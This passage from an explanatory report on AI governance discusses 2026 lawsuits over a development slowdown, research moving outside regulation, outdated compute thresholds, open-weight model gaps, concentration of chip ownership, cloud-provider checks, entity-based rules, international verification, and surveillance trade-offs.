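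*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) says the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and do not object when companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

Proving an agreement will probably be the hardest part of the case. Executives can praise a rival's essay without promising to do anything, and antitrust law lets competitors copy one another if each decides to do so independently. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which employees of several companies asked the government to support a slowdown, but the plaintiffs say they accept requests for a law. As of 19 September, the day after the suit became public, the claims were unproven and the companies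 had not responded to requests for comment.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because defending it costs money and exposes internal messages. That risk gives companies a reason to act alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The Defense Production Act also protects approved agreements, which could include an agreement on a common pace for training runs. That would require a president who wanted a slowdown, and Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

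The second lawsuit seeks the opposite. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a California state court, asking a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning in an investor filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

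California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta name five practices in their complaint, including the development of AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No California law forbids either of these as such, so the nonprofits face a harder task than someone suing over a particular break-in. They must also show that they lost money or property, although California's highest court ruled in 2023 that resources an organisation spends fighting the practice can sometimes count.

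A judge who agreed with the groups would have to decide which models were too advanced and when work could resume. California courts sometimes refuse to issue orders that would make them do a regulator's job. An order to stop research could prevent scientists from publishing, so it would raise more First Amendment problems than an order to stop training. By 13 November no court had ruled on the claims, and no defendant had filed a response.

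The two suits do not impose conflicting obligations on the companies. If a court ordered all of them to stop, they would be obeying the order, not an agreement with their competitors. The same would be true if Congress required a slowdown.

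## Research that moves outside the regulated institutions

A restriction on AI research can fail even if it survives every court challenge, because the research can move to people, companies or countries that the rule does not cover. This movement is called displacement. Some start-ups that hope to edit embryos have looked abroad to avoid restrictions at home, whereas He Jiankui stayed in China and relied on forged paperwork.

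In AI, five groups can fall outside a rule:

- Independent researchers, who have no university ethics board and no grant to lose.
- Small companies whose models stay below a compute threshold, or whose revenue is too low for the rule to apply.
- People who download a model's weights and then change or run the model themselves.
- Developers in other countries.
- The staff of a regulated company, who can keep using an unreleased model if the rule applies only to releases.

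### When a refusal makes things worse

The expected number of accidents depends on how many projects move, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose researchers propose 100 risky projects, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious accident inside a regulated institution and a 0.4 percent chance outside one, where nobody checks the precautions. The expected number of accidents is the number of projects in each setting multiplied by the chance of an accident there, added together.

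| Policy | Projects inside | Projects outside | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 at 0.1% | None | 0.1 |
| Refuse all, and 20 resume outside | None | 20 at 0.4% | 0.08 |
| Refuse all, and 25 resume outside | None | 25 at 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Refuse all, and 40 resume outside | None | 40 at 0.4% | 0.16 |
| A licence that halves the risk and drives out 5 | 95 at 0.05% | 5 at 0.4% | 0.0675 |

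Refusing every project increases the total risk if more than 25 of them resume outside the regulated institutions, where the risk is four times as high. If the risk there were ten times as high, the threshold would be 10 projects. The licence is safer than refusing every project if at least 17 of the refused projects would resume outside.

The example covers only accidents, so it leaves out whatever the abandoned projects would have discovered. It also leaves out the time researchers would need to start again elsewhere, which counts in favour of refusal. However, the people most willing to move may be the least careful, in which case the average risk outside would be higher than 0.4 percent.

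How many AI projects would move depends mainly on what the work requires. Few organisations can assemble tens of thousands of chips, so most developers refused permission for a frontier training run could not easily do it elsewhere in the same country. But if a university board forbids a scientist to modify a downloadable model, many people outside the university could do the same work.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

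Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better training methods and data. Estimates of how quickly the requirement falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the decline at a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, suggests a factor of 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers often don't know how much computation a model took, and the tests they use to compare models become too easy within a few years.

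Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today, which is the threshold in the American state laws. On Ho's best guess, a developer could produce it with 10^25 operations a year from now. This tenfold reduction would take more than three years at the slow end of his range and about seven months at the fast end. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chips also deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so the same number of operations costs about a third less.

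Strong models already fall below the thresholds. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train it, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is about 11 times as high. If that figure is right, GPT-5 falls below the American threshold.

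Ho suspects that much of the saving comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate to train weaker ones. If so, trailing companies depend partly on the leading ones, and a rule that slowed the leaders would also slow some of their followers.

Thresholds also miss what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that none attaches duties to inference, the computation used to run a model, although many models perform better when they run for longer. Thresholds can miss specialised models too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a model trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field despite poor scores on general tests.

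### Downloadable and foreign models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A government that controls closed models alone can therefore keep an ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up.

Most recent estimates put open-weight models between 4 and 10 months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI's average for general ability was 4 months, but CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*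 found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, led to bolder claims in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web programming. But a hacking test is better evidence for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, and in the one run by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

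A few months can still be valuable, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. It also reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover open models as of August 2026.

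### Who has the chips

Far fewer organizations own large-scale computing than can run a model. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that can regulate those five American companies can see most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model.

Regulating large computing clusters does little to control models that already exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Other developers could also rent large clusters, since the leading AI companies don't use them all. Epoch AI found that a lot of computing power lies outside those companies.

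Concentration also means that a great deal of research happens inside a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between serving customers and research, including training. A rule that covers only what customers receive would not apply to the research half, and the state laws require only reports on some of its risks.

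### Rules for companies that rent out computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government could ask the chips' owners to help enforce a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips checks the notification before giving the developer access to them. A government could turn this into a licensing system by requiring developers to register first.

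The provider would also have to measure how much computation each customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time in seconds and the number of chips. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 10^25 operations, which would be enough to require notice to the EU.

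Such records would improve on current practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on figures that developers reported themselves. But each provider sees only its own customers, so providers would have to share information about who rents what, which would cost money and expose business secrets. Google and Meta own chips that their in-house laboratories use, so they would be checking on themselves.

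### Rules for developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a model's training compute should no longer determine who must follow the rules. They suggest, as an example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare this approach to banking, where regulators supervise the whole firm because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

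One of their two main reasons is that training compute is hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computation that one model uses to write training data for another. Two states could decide differently and so disagree about whether a model was covered. The other reason is that some dangers don't come from any single large model. A company might lose a valuable training method to a spy, fail to notice a disloyal employee, or run hundreds of small models together.

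This approach closes the internal-use gap best because the duties apply to everything the company does. A large developer could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to disregard the split, as they already do in banking and labour law. However, the approach doesn't cover small developers at all, no matter how dangerous their work is. The American state laws add a revenue test but keep a compute threshold, so they still have the problems of measuring computation.

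Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If many people could build or run such models, a rule for a few large companies would still be useful but no longer enough.

### Verification between countries

Domestic rules don't bind developers abroad, so governments may refuse to slow their own companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked about a pause, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. An international agreement would need verification, a way for each country to check that the others are keeping their promises.

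Under the strict agreement Barnett describes, governments would ban training above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, which might mean regularly interviewing leading researchers. These research restrictions could fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to take part. Barnett adds that governments wanting a high level of assurance would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

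The technology isn't ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* presents only a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's traffic in a way rival countries could trust. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought hardware could do this between rival states after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

Inspectors would also have to find undeclared computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposed agreements and found that they concentrate on monitoring known facilities. As the computation needed for a violation fell, finding hidden facilities would be the first task to become impractical. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving about 4.5 million unaccounted for or only loosely attributed.

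The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust, so political hostility doesn't rule out an agreement. But compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count, because nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. An agreement would therefore work much better if it were reached before a dangerous model exists.

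### Liability, grants and journals

Liability can apply to a small company or an independent researcher without anyone inspecting their work in advance, and it costs the government little. But it can discourage a university or a small developer from publishing a useful model, because they might have to pay for harm that strangers do with it. A researcher with no assets also has little to lose from a lawsuit, and a foreign developer may never appear in court.

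Funders and journals can impose conditions without a new law. Stanford's ethics review works because the funder holds back the grant. Funders could go further by copying the 2026 US policy on pathogens, which requires universities that take federal life-science money to look for dangerous work funded from other sources. These conditions burden researchers with paperwork and delay, including many whose projects carry little risk.

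Journals have less influence over safety because they usually see a paper after the experiment is over. They can make a careless study less rewarding, but they cannot prevent an accident during the experiment. Journals and funders both have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and doesn't need to publish. Many company studies never reach an ethics board for the same reasons.

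### The cost of watching everyone

Each of these gaps is a reason to broaden the rules, but enforcing broader rules requires monitoring more people. A regulator can supervise a few large developers by inspecting their offices and data centres. To control everyone who might modify a downloaded model, it would have to monitor small computers and private research. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would pose "serious risks to personal liberty", and they doubt that such limits would work without close cooperation between countries.

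Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also warn that controls on computing could threaten privacy, concentrate power and leak commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, using methods that reveal as little as possible about customers' work, and reviewing the controls regularly. Those limits would protect most people, but they would also exempt dangerous models that are small and specialised.

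The objection is strongest against rules that try to close that last gap. If training a dangerous model keeps getting cheaper, a government that lowers its threshold every year will eventually be monitoring ordinary businesses and hobbyists. Barnett proposes acting early, while dangerous training still needs large clusters and a regulator has few places to watch. He would also steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them, which would make later control easier but give cloud companies a record of much more private work.

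Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead respond to widespread dangerous models by investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Repairing software in hospitals and power stations is slow and expensive, but it requires no surveillance of researchers, and it helps against attackers whose models came from a country or laboratory that no regulator could reach.
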